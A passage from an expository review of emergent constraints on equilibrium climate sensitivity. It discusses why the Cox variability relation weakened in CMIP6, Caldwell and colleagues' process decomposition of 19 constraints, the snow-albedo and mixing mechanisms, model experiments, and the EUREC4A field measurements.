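These solutions address the objection about the deep ocean, but not the objection from the climate-science blog RealClimate (2018) that the feedbacks acting on short fluctuations may differ from those acting on lasting warming. Some feedbacks respond quickly, while those involving the ocean and the carbon cycle may be slow. All three simple models use the same λ for both, so they assume the point in dispute. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected that El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, doesn't behave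 like noise that fades away, and none of the three models includes anything like it. The best reply to both objections is that the full climate models in CMIP5 do have several feedbacks and their own versions of El Niño, and the predicted relation still appeared in them.

### Why the relation weakened in CMIP6

In the 2024 paper, Williamson and colleagues compared 15 CMIP5 models with 33 CMIP6 models over the years 1880 to 2005. The correlation between Ψ and ECS was much weaker in the newer models, falling from 0.66 in CMIP5 to 0.31 in CMIP6. Even 0.31 partly reflected a lucky choice of runs. Many modelling centres run the same model several times from different starting points, and when they picked one run per model at random, the average correlation in CMIP6 was 0.18. In CMIP5, random picks could give anything from 0.14 to 0.82, although such extremes were rare.

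Because the relation came from a derivation, they could go through its assumptions one by one:

1. The one-layer model describes temperature well on timescales between a year and the 55-year window. They concluded that this still held well enough for practical purposes.
2. Removing the trend leaves only the response to random noise. This is not strictly true, as the critics had shown, but they considered it close enough in both rounds.
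3. Q_2x and σ_Q are unrelated to ECS and vary little compared with Ψ. This held for Q_2x in both rounds, but for σ_Q it failed in CMIP6.

The correlation between σ_Q and ECS was −0.09 in CMIP5 and −0.58 in CMIP6, so the more sensitive CMIP6 models tended to have weaker noise. As described above, the two effects then oppose each other and the differences in Ψ shrink. Williamson and colleagues found a strong relation with ECS in both rounds when they used Ψ/σ_Q as the predictor instead of Ψ. They concluded that the theory still applies and that only the assumption about σ_Q had failed.

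The way they estimated σ_Q makes this less convincing than it sounds. They couldn't measure it directly, so they rearranged the variance formula to get

σ_Q = σ_T √(2λC),

with λ and C taken from simulations in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples. But if Ψ is divided by this expression, σ_T cancels and λ remains. Since λ also determines ECS, some of the recovered correlation is there by construction. The correlation of −0.58 has a similar problem. Suppose that temperature fluctuations in CMIP6 don't grow with sensitivity, for whatever reason. Sensitive models have a small λ, so the formula will tend to assign them weak noise even if the real cause lies elsewhere.

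In another, more informative test, they built a one-layer copy of each climate model and gave every copy the same noise. The CMIP5 copies reproduced the correlation in the full models, but the CMIP6 copies gave a much higher correlation than the full models did. This suggests that the weaker correlation in the full CMIP6 models comes from the size of their fluctuations, not from the other parameters.

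Williamson and colleagues don't know why σ_Q became related to ECS. They suggest that σ_Q may include the effect of clouds that react within a year, since cloud feedbacks differ more between models in CMIP6. In that case σ_Q would contain part of the feedback that the constraint is meant to measure, as well as noise. This would fit with Caldwell and colleagues' finding that Ψ is strongly correlated with the feedback from clouds' reflection of sunlight.

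The theory also gets the size of the relation wrong. When Williamson and colleagues pooled both rounds, including control runs, ECS was roughly twice what the one-layer formula predicts and about 1.3 times what the two-layer version predicts. They therefore recommend taking the slope from the climate models and using the theory only for the form of the relation. That means no longer relying on the agreement between 12.1 and 12.2, which in 2018 had looked like the best evidence for the derivation.

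They could not produce a constraint from CMIP6 because they had no way to observe σ_Q. But the derivation helped them find roughly where the relation failed, which nobody could do for the double-ITCZ constraint.

### When one variable's past can predict another's response

Cox and colleagues relate fluctuations in the present climate to its response to carbon dioxide. Other constraints relate two responses to the same forcing. For example, Tokarska and colleagues use past warming to predict future warming. Ragone and Lucarini (2026), in *A mathematical framework for dynamic emergent constraints in climate science*, derive a condition that constraints of the second kind must meet.

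They start from the fact that, for a small enough push, a variable's response at any moment is a weighted sum of the pushes it has received so far. If two variables respond to the same push, the push can be eliminated from the equations. This gives Y as a weighted sum of X:

Y(t) = ∫ G(s) X(t − s) ds,

where G(s) is the weight on the value that X had s years earlier. Ragone and Lucarini call G the proxy Green's function. The push itself can only affect Y afterwards, but G may also put weight on negative values of s, which are future values of X. Suppose, for example, that X reacts to everything five years later than Y does. To work out Y today, you would need to know X five years from now.

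X can predict Y only if G uses the past of X and not its future. Ragone and Lucarini measure this with a causality index, which is one minus the ratio of the size of the future weights to the size of the past weights. The index is 1 if G puts no weight on the future, and zero or negative if the future weights are at least as large as the past weights.

An ordinary emergent relationship, in which Y is a multiple of X at the same moment, is a special case. It applies when the data are averages over periods much longer than the time for which past values of X matter. Averaging can also remove the need for future values of X, because it smooths out short delays.

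Ragone and Lucarini tested this in a low-resolution version of a Max Planck Institute climate model. They estimated the weights from 20 simulations in which carbon dioxide doubled instantly. Then they used the weights to predict one variable from another in simulations where carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year until it doubled.

Global temperature predicted global precipitation badly with yearly data, but almost perfectly with averages over 10 years or more. Predicting temperature from precipitation was harder. With yearly data, the predicted temperature fell as the real one rose, and a good match needed averages of at least 20 years. One likely reason is that precipitation drops at first when carbon dioxide doubles, because the gas warms the air before the sea surface has warmed enough to supply more moisture.

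Prediction was more one-sided for the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Temperature predicted the circulation's strength well when both were averaged over more than about 10 years, but the circulation never predicted temperature well over any averaging period. In these simulations the circulation weakens quickly and then recovers over centuries while the temperature keeps rising, so the same strength can occur at quite different temperatures. The causality index for this pair rose when the averages exceeded about 50 years, but the long-term predictions were still wrong. A high index is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good prediction.

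We could not have detected this difference in direction with an ordinary correlation, because its value is the same whichever variable is on the horizontal axis. The averaging period also matters for choosing X, since a variable that works well with 20-year averages may be useless with yearly data, even if the two variables are physically connected.

Here, "causal" refers only to Granger causality, meaning that the past of X helps to predict Y. It does not refer to causality in Judea Pearl's sense, in which changing X by itself would change Y. In these simulations, carbon dioxide drives both variables, so one can predict the other without causing it. The weights would also differ if something else drove the climate, such as a change in the Earth's orbit.

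Confusing the two meanings can lead to serious mistakes. Ragone and Lucarini mention other researchers who used a similar formula to argue that rising carbon dioxide does not cause global warming. A later comment showed that the causal link does appear on timescales of several decades.

Their theory also implies that an X that tracks the push closely will predict almost any Y. They suggest this may explain why researchers have found so many emergent constraints with no obvious physical link between the two quantities. But they studied how two variables change over time within one model. An emergent constraint also requires the weights to be similar across models and in the real climate, which can't be tested with a single model.

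## Checking that the correlation comes from the process named

Most constraints on ECS are supported by a verbal explanation rather than a derivation. The explanation usually names a process, such as the loss of low cloud as the sea warms, which researchers can check. If X predicts ECS because both depend on low clouds, then differences in low clouds should account for most of the correlation between X and ECS. Caldwell and colleagues developed a way to measure how much of the correlation a process accounts for and applied it to 19 published constraints.

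### Splitting a correlation into parts

The method starts from the formula ECS = F/λ, where F is again the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide. For CMIP5, Caldwell and colleagues write λ as a sum of six parts. One is the Planck response, the extra heat that any warmer body radiates. The others are feedbacks from water vapour, the lapse rate, surface albedo, the sunlight that clouds reflect (shortwave) and the heat that clouds trap (longwave).

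Because λ is in the denominator, its parts don't simply add up to ECS. But for a model that isn't too far from the average,

ECS ≈ F̄/λ̄ + F′/λ̄ − (F̄/λ̄²)(λ′₁ + λ′₂ + …).

A bar marks the average over all the models, and a prime marks one model's departure from that average. The first term is the same for every model. Each other term, T_j, is how many degrees higher or lower a model's ECS is because its F, or one of its feedbacks, differs from the average.

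Suppose F̄ is 3.6 watts per square metre and λ̄ is 1.2 watts per square metre per degree, so the average ECS is 3 degrees. If one model's clouds lower λ by 0.2 more than average, its cloud term is (3.6/1.2²) × 0.2, or 0.5 degrees. The model's exact ECS is 3.6/1.0, or 3.6 degrees. That is 0.6 degrees above the average, so the remaining 0.1 degrees goes into an error term. A second error term covers any gap between the sum of the separate feedbacks and the model's actual λ.

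Now that ECS is a sum, the correlation is one too. The covariance of X with a sum equals the sum of its covariances with the parts, so

corr(X, ECS) = Σ_j [σ(T_j)/σ(ECS)] × corr(X, T_j),

where σ is the standard deviation across models. A process therefore contributes a lot only if it differs a lot between models and X also follows it closely.

In CMIP5, the weight σ(T_j)/σ(ECS) averages 1.22 for clouds, 0.62 for F, 0.43 for water vapour and lapse rate together, 0.32 for surface albedo and 0.12 for the Planck response. The cloud weight can exceed one because other terms partly cancel the differences that clouds produce. The two error terms have weights of 0.45 and 0.25, which are not negligible, but Caldwell and colleagues found that these terms generally contributed little to the correlations.

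Each T_j is an average over the globe, so its contribution can be split again by region:

contribution of process j = Σ_k w_k [σ(T_jk)/σ(ECS)] × corr(X, T_jk).

Here k indexes the grid boxes, and w_k is the share of the Earth's area that box k covers. The result is a map of where the correlation comes from.

Suppose two hypothetical predictors both correlate with ECS at 0.65. Clouds contribute 0.63 to the first correlation, the lapse rate −0.12, F 0.10 and everything else 0.04. For the second, clouds contribute 0.27, surface albedo 0.20 and F 0.18. A graph of ECS against X could look equally good for both, but only the first meets Caldwell and colleagues' factor-of-two rule and could plausibly be explained by clouds alone.

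Dividing the second predictor's contributions by the CMIP5 weights gives a correlation of 0.22 with the cloud term and 0.63 with the albedo term. The predictor is much more closely related to albedo, but clouds make the largest contribution because the cloud term has a larger weight than the albedo term.

The test has a weakness. Clouds cause most of the spread in ECS, so almost anything that correlates strongly with ECS will get much of its correlation from clouds. Even if random numbers were chosen because they happened to correlate with ECS, their correlation would on average split in the same proportions as ECS. A constraint that is supposed to work through clouds can therefore pass by luck. The test is more informative when such a constraint fails, or when the map shows an unusually large contribution from the region named in the explanation.

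### The verdicts on 19 constraints

Caldwell and colleagues combined the decomposition with a check on whether each correlation held in different ensembles. They judged four constraints credible, six not credible, and three ambiguous. Another six had no explanation clear enough to test.

| Verdict | Constraint | What X measures | Correlation with ECS in CMIP5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | Sherwood D | Mixing of low-level air by the large-scale circulation, tropical east Pacific and Atlantic | 0.40 |
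| Credible | Brient Shal | Share of shallow tropical clouds whose tops are very low | 0.38 |
| Credible | Zhai | Seasonal change in low cloud per degree of sea temperature | −0.73 |
| Credible | Brient Alb | Change in the reflectivity of tropical low-cloud regions per degree of sea temperature | −0.71 |
| Not credible | Covey | Size of the seasonal temperature cycle | 0.35 |
| Not credible | Trenberth | Energy balance over the southern hemisphere | −0.22 |
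| Not credible | Fasullo D | Humidity in a dry subtropical zone | −0.26 |
| Not credible | Fasullo M | Humidity in a moist tropical zone | 0.15 |
| Not credible | Sherwood S | Mixing of low-level air by small-scale convection | 0.37 |
| Not credible | Sherwood LTMI | Sum of Sherwood D and Sherwood S | 0.65 |
| Ambiguous | Qu | Year-to-year change in subtropical low cloud per degree of sea temperature | −0.29 |
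| Ambiguous | Lipat | Southern edge of the tropical overturning circulation | −0.46 |
| Ambiguous | Cox | Size and persistence of global temperature fluctuations | 0.63 |
| Untestable | Volodin | Difference in cloud cover between the tropics and southern midlatitudes | −0.60 |
| Untestable | Siler | How far clouds are dim over warm seas and bright over cold ones | 0.54 |
| Untestable | Klein ctp-tau | Error in the height and thickness of clouds | −0.74 |
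| Untestable | Klein TCA | Error in total cloud cover | −0.71 |
| Untestable | Su | Error in the pattern of humidity | 0.58 |
| Untestable | Tian | Strength of the double ITCZ | −0.60 |

The verdicts have little to do with the strength of the correlation. Klein ctp-tau has the strongest correlation in the table, but nobody has explained it, and Caldwell and colleagues could compute it for only nine models. Two of the four credible constraints have correlations of about 0.4. Even with a perfect measurement, each would leave about 92% of the spread in ECS, so a credible constraint may do little to narrow a projection.

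Four of the six rejected constraints did not hold up in different ensembles. The Covey constraint's correlation changed sign, from −0.36 in CMIP3 to 0.35 in CMIP5. The other two are Sherwood S and the combined Sherwood index, which is the sum of Sherwood S and Sherwood D. Sherwood S should work through low clouds, but most of its correlation in CMIP5 came from other terms. The combined index has a much better correlation than either part alone, but Caldwell and colleagues rejected it because they accepted the explanation for only one of the parts. The contribution from other terms may also help explain why the combined index predicted ECS better than it predicted low clouds, a result Klein and Hall had found troubling.

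The Volodin constraint is the most frustrating of the untestable ones. Volodin found it in CMIP3, and it held in CMIP5, a test that most of the older constraints failed. The proposed reason is that clouds will respond to warming much as they now vary between cold and warm seas. But the circulation also shapes that geographical pattern, and Caldwell and colleagues call the logic dubious.

The decomposition can still help with constraints like these, because it narrows the search for an explanation. For example, the correlation for Klein TCA comes mainly from heat trapped by tropical clouds, while the one for Tian, the double-ITCZ constraint, comes from sunlight reflected by clouds in many regions. Explaining the Tian correlation would therefore require a reason why rainfall in the southeast Pacific is connected with clouds over much of the globe.

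### When the named process is only part of the story

Qu's constraint is based on the low clouds over the subtropical oceans that Klein and Hall had rated promising. Models in which a warmer sea removes more low cloud should have a higher ECS. In CMIP5, the correlation between this cloud response and ECS was only −0.29, and most of it came from terms other than the clouds' reflection of sunlight.

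Caldwell and colleagues then divided the shortwave cloud feedback into changes in the amount of cloud and changes in how strongly the clouds scatter light. The amount of low cloud contributed in the expected way and in the expected regions, but the change in scattering cancelled that contribution. The explanation could therefore be right about cloud amount even though the constraint on ECS fails. That is a good reason to use this X to constrain the change in low-cloud amount instead.

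The Lipat constraint has almost the reverse problem. It uses the Hadley cell, the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. As the climate warms, the cell expands towards the poles, and its thinner cloud cover replaces the heavy cloud of the midlatitudes. A model whose cell stops further north can lose more midlatitude cloud, so it should have a higher ECS.

With its sign reversed, the correlation in CMIP5 is 0.46, of which clouds contribute 0.39 and F contributes 0.07. The large cloud contribution would strongly support the proposed mechanism if it came mainly from the band between about 28°S and 48°S, where the cloud loss should happen. That band contributes more than it does for other constraints, but it is not the main source. Nobody has explained why the edge of the Hadley cell should be related to cloud changes elsewhere, so Caldwell and colleagues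 left the constraint unconfirmed.

They were more lenient with Sherwood D. Its correlation of 0.40 consists of 0.46 from clouds, −0.15 from F and 0.09 from everything else. The tropical east Pacific and Atlantic, where X measures the mixing, contribute a good deal, but the west Pacific contributes more. Brient Alb has a similar flaw. Clouds contribute 0.87 to a total of 0.71 (again with the sign reversed), but rising air near the equator contributes more than expected for a constraint about clouds in sinking air. The difference in treatment is partly fair, because Sherwood's explanation is unclear about where the clouds should change. A stricter reader could still put both constraints in the ambiguous group with Lipat.

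The maps for every constraint also tend to highlight the same regions, especially the tropical Pacific, because the models' clouds differ most there. A large contribution from the tropical Pacific is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation.

The test doesn't apply to the Cox constraint, because its derivation doesn't single out any feedback. Yet the shortwave cloud feedback dominates the constraint's correlation with ECS, and across models the predictor correlates at 0.8 with both Zhai and Klein TCA, which are measures of clouds. These results neither support nor undermine the derivation. If Ψ follows λ, it should follow whatever makes λ differ between models, which is mostly clouds, but a chance correlation would probably look the same. Caldwell and colleagues reasonably called the constraint uncertain.

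### How far to trust the verdicts

All four credible constraints involve tropical low clouds, and all four imply an ECS towards the upper end of the models' range. For Sherwood D, only models with an ECS above 3.4 degrees match the observations. The four results agree, but they may not be independent of each other.

They may not be separate, though. Zhai and Brient Alb share an explanation, and Caldwell and colleagues regard them as the same mechanism. Sherwood D, Zhai and Brient Alb also correlate with one another at between 0.3 and 0.5. Some correlation is inevitable, because researchers proposed these predictors for their correlation with ECS. If they all measure one process, their agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from an error in any one measurement, but a mistake in how the models represent that process would affect them all. If they measure different processes, researchers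 need to add up the effects, which they can't do until they know how the processes overlap. Caldwell and colleagues therefore didn't combine the predictors into an estimate of ECS.

The choice of models can also change whether a constraint appears credible. Caldwell and colleagues first used only CMIP5 models that passed a check on the accuracy of the feedback calculations, then included all the models to get a larger sample. This made little difference for 17 of the constraints, but the correlation for Qu weakened from −0.63 to −0.29, and the one for Brient Shal rose from 0.05 to 0.38. Brient Shal is one of the four credible constraints, but its correlation depends on the larger sample, so it seems safer to count only three, two of which share a mechanism.

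Another difficulty comes from how Caldwell and colleagues calculated F. For CMIP5, they took simulations in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples, plotted the planet's energy imbalance against its warming, and fitted a straight line. The line's slope gives λ, and its value at zero warming gives F. If the line is too steep, its value at zero warming will also be too high, so errors in λ and F occur together and have opposite effects on ECS. They suspected that this might explain why F and clouds oppose each other on their maps.

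Simulations with fixed sea surface temperatures can give F without relying on that line. In *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks Responsible for Larger Range*, such simulations suggest that F and the shortwave cloud feedback really do oppose each other in CMIP5, but are weakly related in the other direction in CMIP6. A predictor that follows clouds might therefore lose some of its correlation through F in CMIP5 and gain some in CMIP6, even if it follows clouds equally well in both.

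The method also misses nonlinear relations, because it uses only linear correlations. Some researchers instead compare the average X of high-ECS and low-ECS models. This may be better at finding nonlinear relations, but Caldwell and colleagues can't split that comparison by process.

### Verifying the snow mechanism

For the snow-albedo constraint, researchers have traced the correlation much further, to particular choices in how models represent snow and forest. Hall and Qu had already narrowed the models' disagreement to one term, the change in the ground's albedo per degree of warming. In *What Controls the Strength of Snow-Albedo Feedback?*, Qu and Hall (2007) then investigated why that term differs between models.

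If snow covers a fraction f of the land, the average albedo is f α_snow + (1 − f) α_ground. Here α_ground is the albedo of land without snow, and α_snow is the albedo of fully snow-covered land, including any trees that stand above the snow. For a small change in temperature,

Δα/ΔT = (α_snow − α_ground) Δf/ΔT + f Δα_snow/ΔT.

The first part is the effect of losing snow cover, and the second is the effect of the remaining snow darkening as it warms. Qu and Hall found that the first part accounts for most of the feedback and most of the differences between models. Those differences come mostly from α_snow.

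The contrast α_snow − α_ground multiplies the loss of snow both in spring and over a century, so brighter snow-covered land raises X and Y together. Across CMIP5 models, α_snow still ranged from 0.39 to 0.75. Suppose bare ground has an albedo of 0.2 and each degree of warming uncovers another 2% of the land. The land's albedo would then fall by about 0.4 percentage points per degree in the model with the darkest snow-covered land and by 1.1 in the model with the brightest.

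The match in location between the seasonal and long-term differences is also better support than Lipat or Sherwood D got from their maps.

Qu and Hall also linked α_snow to how models treat forests. Models that don't represent the forest canopy separately usually have bright snow-covered land and a strong feedback, often stronger than observed. Those that represent it separately usually have darker snow-covered land and a feedback that is too weak. Qu and Hall suggested that the second group might make the snow or the snowy canopy too dark, or let vegetation hide too much of the snow. In *Why Do Models Produce Spread in Snow Albedo Feedback?*, Thackeray, Qu and Hall (2018) similarly attributed most of the spread in later models to differences in the formulas for snowpack, vegetation and albedo.

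A model can still match the observed X for the wrong reasons, by getting the total right but the mixture of its two parts wrong. In *Using models and satellite observations to evaluate the strength of snow albedo*, Fletcher, Zhao and colleagues (2012) estimated the two parts of the feedback from satellite data for 1982 to 1999. Loss of snow cover supplied 69% of the observed feedback and darkening snow supplied 31%, whereas an earlier analysis of models had found 80% and 20%. Over the Arctic, the darkening effect was 50 to 100% weaker in every model they examined than in the observations. The seasonal and long-term values correlated strongly for both parts, but less strongly for darkening snow, so the mechanism that Qu and Hall identified is best supported for the loss of snow cover.

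The measured value of X is less settled than the mechanism. Fletcher and colleagues found that the average feedback in 17 CMIP3 models was 7% stronger than observed, while Hall and Qu, using a different satellite record, had found the feedback too weak in most of their models. Verifying the mechanism gives researchers good reason to use the relation, but they still need an accurate measurement of X.

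The snow relation held in CMIP6. Thackeray, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6*, found that a similar relation for sea ice also held, though it was slightly weaker than before. The spread among models was still about as large as in CMIP5, because a few models that simulated snow cover, surface albedo or sea ice thickness poorly offset the improvement in many of the others.

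Identifying the right process doesn't prove that it causes the correlation. Models that differ in one formula usually differ in many others, and one of those other differences could affect both X and the process in the explanation. This is a small worry for snow, because the same contrast appears in the equations for both X and Y. It is a bigger worry for Sherwood D, because the same formulas may control both the mixing of air and the response of low clouds, without the mixing causing the response. To check, modellers need to change the mixing while leaving the other formulas alone, and see whether the clouds respond differently to warming.

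## Testing the mechanism by experiment in models and by measurement in nature

In a climate model, researchers can change one process, leave the rest alone and run the same decades again, which nobody can do with the Earth. Webb, Lock and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of parametrized convection on cloud feedback*, point out that comparisons of existing models can usually show only that the results are consistent with a proposed mechanism. An experiment has a better chance of proving the mechanism wrong. For example, if a process is supposed to strengthen a feedback, suppressing it should weaken the feedback.

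An experiment that tests an emergent constraint has to change X as well as Y. Suppose the line fitted across the models has slope b. If modellers alter a process so that X changes by ΔX, and the mechanism is right, Y should change by roughly bΔX. If Y changes without any change in X, the process affects the projection but can't be what produces the correlation.

Modellers can vary the numbers inside one model's formulas, replace a whole formula, or switch a process off in several models.

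### Varying the numbers in one model

Varying the parameter values in a single model produces a perturbed-parameter ensemble. In 2011 Daniel Klocke and colleagues used one to show how easily such an ensemble can mislead. They made 500 versions of the atmosphere model ECHAM5 by varying 12 uncertain parameters, most of them related to clouds. They ranked the versions by how well each reproduced present-day clouds, radiation and rainfall, and calculated ECS for every tenth one. The ECS values were distributed much like those in CMIP3, and changes in clouds caused most of the differences in both ensembles.

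A version's overall accuracy had no relation to its ECS, so Klocke and colleagues looked for a narrower measure that did. They focused on the parts of the tropical oceans where air sinks and the lower atmosphere is moderately stable, which make up about 2.5% of the globe. Low clouds there strongly affect ECS. Versions with smaller errors in the sunlight these clouds reflect tended to have a higher ECS, with a correlation of −0.53 between error and ECS. Giving more weight to the accurate versions raised the average ECS from 3.41 to 3.76 degrees and cut the standard deviation from 0.56 to 0.43 degrees.

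The relation was absent in CMIP3, and the same weighting left the distribution of ECS unchanged. Someone with only the ECHAM5 ensemble could still have offered a plausible explanation for the relation, since the measure concerned the relevant clouds and region.

Sanderson and colleagues explain why relations like this are easy to find among variants of one model. Suppose a single parameter p largely determines both quantities, so that X = g(p) and Y = h(p). Eliminating p then gives Y as a function of X, even if neither influences the other. In ECHAM5, Klocke and colleagues varied one pair of parameters together, which explained 44% of the variance in ECS. One parameter sets how quickly shallow clouds draw in the surrounding air, and the other sets how much air clouds carry above the level where they stop being buoyant. A model with a different cloud formula has a different g and h, and may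 not have p.

Sanderson and colleagues also recall a 2005 ensemble that was large enough to rule out chance, but whose relations still predicted ECS inaccurately for the CMIP models. It is also a sign of trouble when no version of a model satisfies all of its constraints at once. In one model, for example, the parameter values that worked best for the Amazon rainforest differed from those that worked best for Indonesia's forests. No choice of values could correct both, so the fault had to be in the model's formulas.

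Perturbed parameters are more useful for testing a constraint found elsewhere. Kamae, Shiogama and colleagues (2016), in *Lower-tropospheric mixing as a constraint on cloud feedback in a multiparameter multiphysics ensemble*, used them to test Sherwood's combined mixing index, the one that Caldwell and colleagues rejected. They combined the formulas for clouds, convection and turbulence from two versions of an atmosphere model in different ways, and varied the parameters within each combination. ECS ranged from about 2.1 to 10.4 degrees.

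The mixing index followed ECS well in about half of the combinations but not in the rest, because thick mid-level clouds over the equatorial ocean had a large effect on ECS in those. Kamae and colleagues concluded that the index can constrain the low-cloud feedback but can't account for ECS by itself. This agrees with the advice to restate constraints on ECS as constraints on a single process.

### Replacing a formula or removing it

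Vial, Bony and colleagues (2016), in *Coupling between lower-tropospheric convective mixing and low-level clouds*, ran a single-column version of one climate model with two different convection schemes. A convection scheme estimates how much heat and moisture rising air carries upward in currents too small for the model's grid. A single-column model simulates one vertical stack of grid boxes, which makes the surrounding conditions easier to control.

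More mixing reduced low cloud, as Sherwood's explanation requires, but the size of the reduction varied a good deal. Vial and colleagues also note that direct experiments, including Kamae's, don't always give a significant correlation between ECS and measures of mixing. Mixing could therefore reduce low cloud in a model without being the main reason models disagree about ECS.

Webb and colleagues tested that second claim by switching off the convection schemes in ten climate models. Several explanations for the spread in cloud feedbacks had given these schemes a large role, including the one by Sherwood, a co-author of Webb's study.

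They first ran each model with its normal convection scheme, once with observed sea surface temperatures and once with the sea 4 degrees warmer everywhere. Most runs covered 1979 to 2008. Then they repeated both runs with the scheme switched off. In each case, they measured the cloud feedback as the change in the clouds' effect on the planet's energy balance, divided by the change in surface temperature. If differences between the convection schemes caused most of the spread, the models should have agreed much better without them.

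The feedbacks agreed slightly less without the schemes, ranging from −0.52 to 0.80 watts per square metre per degree. That range is 23% wider than the range with the schemes, which was −0.34 to 0.73.

This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models produced much more low cloud without the schemes, and a model with more cloud has more cloud to lose. In the most extreme case, the clouds' present-day cooling effect rose from 31.9 to 80.1 watts per square metre, and the feedback rose from −0.05 to 0.75. Webb and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each feedback by the ratio of the two cooling effects, which reduces this model's 0.75 to 0.30.

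After the correction, the models' range of feedbacks was 15% narrower without convection schemes than with them. The researchers acknowledge that the correction is crude, but it also brought the feedbacks with and without the schemes closer together in most models, which suggests that it removes much of the side effect. The schemes mattered a lot in a few models but couldn't explain most of the disagreement among them all.

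The results most relevant to Sherwood's explanation come from the tropical oceans where shallow clouds dominate. Without the schemes, the feedback from reflected sunlight generally stayed positive there, and the differences between models didn't shrink and even grew slightly in the trade-wind regions. Removing the schemes brought the models much closer together in the regions of heaviest rain, but only for the heat that clouds trap.

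The experiment doesn't rule out mixing as a cause, because the turbulence scheme and the large-scale winds still lift air in a model without a convection scheme. With or without convection schemes, models with less heat and moisture near the top of the lowest layer tended to have a stronger cloud feedback, as expected if stronger mixing dries that layer. Webb and colleagues suggest that another part of the model may control the total amount of mixing, perhaps through how efficiently rising vapour turns into rain. However, measures of mixing like Sherwood's did not correlate reliably with the feedback in both sets of runs.

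### Tracing a disagreement to the radiation code

Global rainfall increases by about 1% per degree of warming in some models and about 3% in others. DeAngelis, Qu and colleagues (2015), in *An observational radiative constraint on hydrologic cycle intensification*, traced much of this difference to the formulas the models use to calculate how much sunlight water vapour absorbs.

The mechanism follows from the atmosphere's energy budget. The atmosphere loses heat by radiation and gains it from sunlight, from contact with the surface and from condensing vapour. For a given amount of warming,

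L ΔP ≈ ΔR − ΔA − ΔH,

where ΔP is the increase in rainfall and L the heat that each unit of vapour releases when it condenses. ΔR is the increase in heat that the atmosphere radiates away, ΔA the increase in sunlight it absorbs, and ΔH the increase in heat it takes directly from the surface. Warmer air holds more vapour, which absorbs more sunlight. If a model makes ΔA too small, it needs more condensation to balance the budget, so its rainfall increases too much.

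In a poster, DeAngelis and colleagues (2016) used simulations in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples to separate the effect of warming from the immediate effect of the gas. The differences in rainfall were strongly related to differences in absorbed sunlight under clear skies.

That left two possibilities: the models might add different amounts of vapour as they warm, or they might calculate different absorption for the same amount of vapour. DeAngelis and colleagues calculated the absorption from each model's change in vapour, using the same fixed table for every model. If the amount of vapour were responsible, most of the disagreement should have remained, but these calculations did not reproduce it. This test is close to an experiment in which every model uses the same radiation code.

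Their X was how much absorbed sunlight changes with the amount of water vapour, from month to month and place to place over the tropical oceans. In most models, this value was lower than observed. The differences came from the radiation codes, and newer, more detailed codes tended to perform better.

This explanation is much more specific than those for most cloud constraints because it identifies the formula, which appears in the budget that determines Y. Researchers can also judge a radiation code by how well it calculates absorption, without knowing anything about future rainfall.

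The size of the correction is less certain. DeAngelis and colleagues estimated in 2015 that representing absorption accurately would reduce the spread in the rainfall increase by about 35% and the average increase by almost 40%. The poster gives about 20% for the average. The two estimates for the average differ by about a factor of two, but both imply that the models exaggerate the increase.

### When one model and many models disagree

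The ECHAM5 relation is the kind that Klein and Hall distrust, and it shouldn't be used to narrow a projection. When a relation holds across CMIP but fails in one model's variants, researchers need to find out which part of the mechanism failed.

If the new parameter values barely changed X, the ensemble didn't test the relation. If X changed and the proposed process changed with it, but Y did not, something else is also affecting Y, as the thick clouds did in Kamae's ensembles. The remedy is to choose a narrower Y. If X changed but the proposed process did not change with it, the mechanism itself is in doubt.

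Agreement between the two kinds of ensemble is encouraging, but it is evidence only about models, and a process that works the same way in all of them can still work differently over a real ocean.

### Does mixing dry out real clouds?

Trade cumuli, the small, shallow clouds that form in the trade winds, cover much of the subtropical oceans and cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. A modest error in their modeled response to warming can therefore have a large effect on estimated ECS. Sherwood's mixing constraint depends heavily on how low clouds like these change.

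Both deep storms and shallow circulations carry vapour out of the lowest layer of air. The energy budget for rainfall limits the deep storms, so the vapour they remove can increase by only a few per cent per degree of warming. Shallow circulations produce little rain, so this limit mostly doesn't apply to them. They remove vapour in proportion to mq, where m is the rate at which they exchange air and q is the amount of vapour in the lowest layer. Since q rises by about 7% per degree, the extra drying is about 0.07mq per degree. A model with twice as much mixing in the present climate therefore gets twice as much extra drying, and should lose more low cloud.

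In *Spread in model climate sensitivity traced to atmospheric convective mixing* (2014), Sherwood and colleagues found that differences in mixing explained about half of the variance in ECS across 43 models. They call the mechanism a "mixing-induced low cloud" feedback, and researchers also call it the mixing-desiccation hypothesis. Nobody had tested it against observations, partly because mixing and cloud amount at cloud base are both hard to measure.

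The EUREC4A field campaign set out to do this near Barbados in January and February 2020. One aircraft flew hour-long circles, about 220 kilometres across and about 10 kilometres up. It dropped more than 800 instruments that measured wind, temperature and humidity as they fell. A second aircraft flew near the base of the clouds and pointed a radar and a lidar (which uses laser light) sideways to measure what fraction of the air contained cloud.

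The researchers calculated the mixing from a budget for the layer of air below the clouds. If the depth of this layer stays constant,

M = E + W,

where M is the flow of air up into the clouds, E is the rate at which the layer draws in drier air from above, and W is the vertical motion of air over the whole circle. They estimated E from the heat and moisture rising from the sea and from conditions at the top of the layer. The winds around the circle gave W, because air that converges near the surface has to rise. Over the month, E averaged 18.3 millimetres per second and W averaged −0.9, giving an M of 17.4.

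The hypothesis treats stronger mixing as a larger E, which dries the layer and leaves less cloud. In 2022 Raphaela Vogel and colleagues published the comparison, using averages over three hours:

| Quantities compared | Sign expected from the hypothesis | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| E and humidity at cloud base | Negative | −0.47 |
| W and humidity at cloud base | No prediction | 0.48 |
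| M and humidity at cloud base | Negative | −0.08 |
| M and cloud fraction at cloud base | Negative | 0.72 |
| Humidity and cloud fraction at cloud base | Positive | 0.36 |

The first correlation supports part of the hypothesis, since drawing in air from above went with drier conditions. But W varied about as much as E and had the opposite relation to humidity, probably because rising air gathers moisture where it is already plentiful. The two effects almost cancelled. Stronger mixing went with more cloud and by itself explained about half of the variation in cloud fraction.

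Here, M came from the falling instruments and cloud fraction from the other aircraft, so the definition of M can't explain the positive correlation between them. Many researchers instead define M as cloud fraction multiplied by the speed of the rising air, which would make a positive correlation unsurprising.

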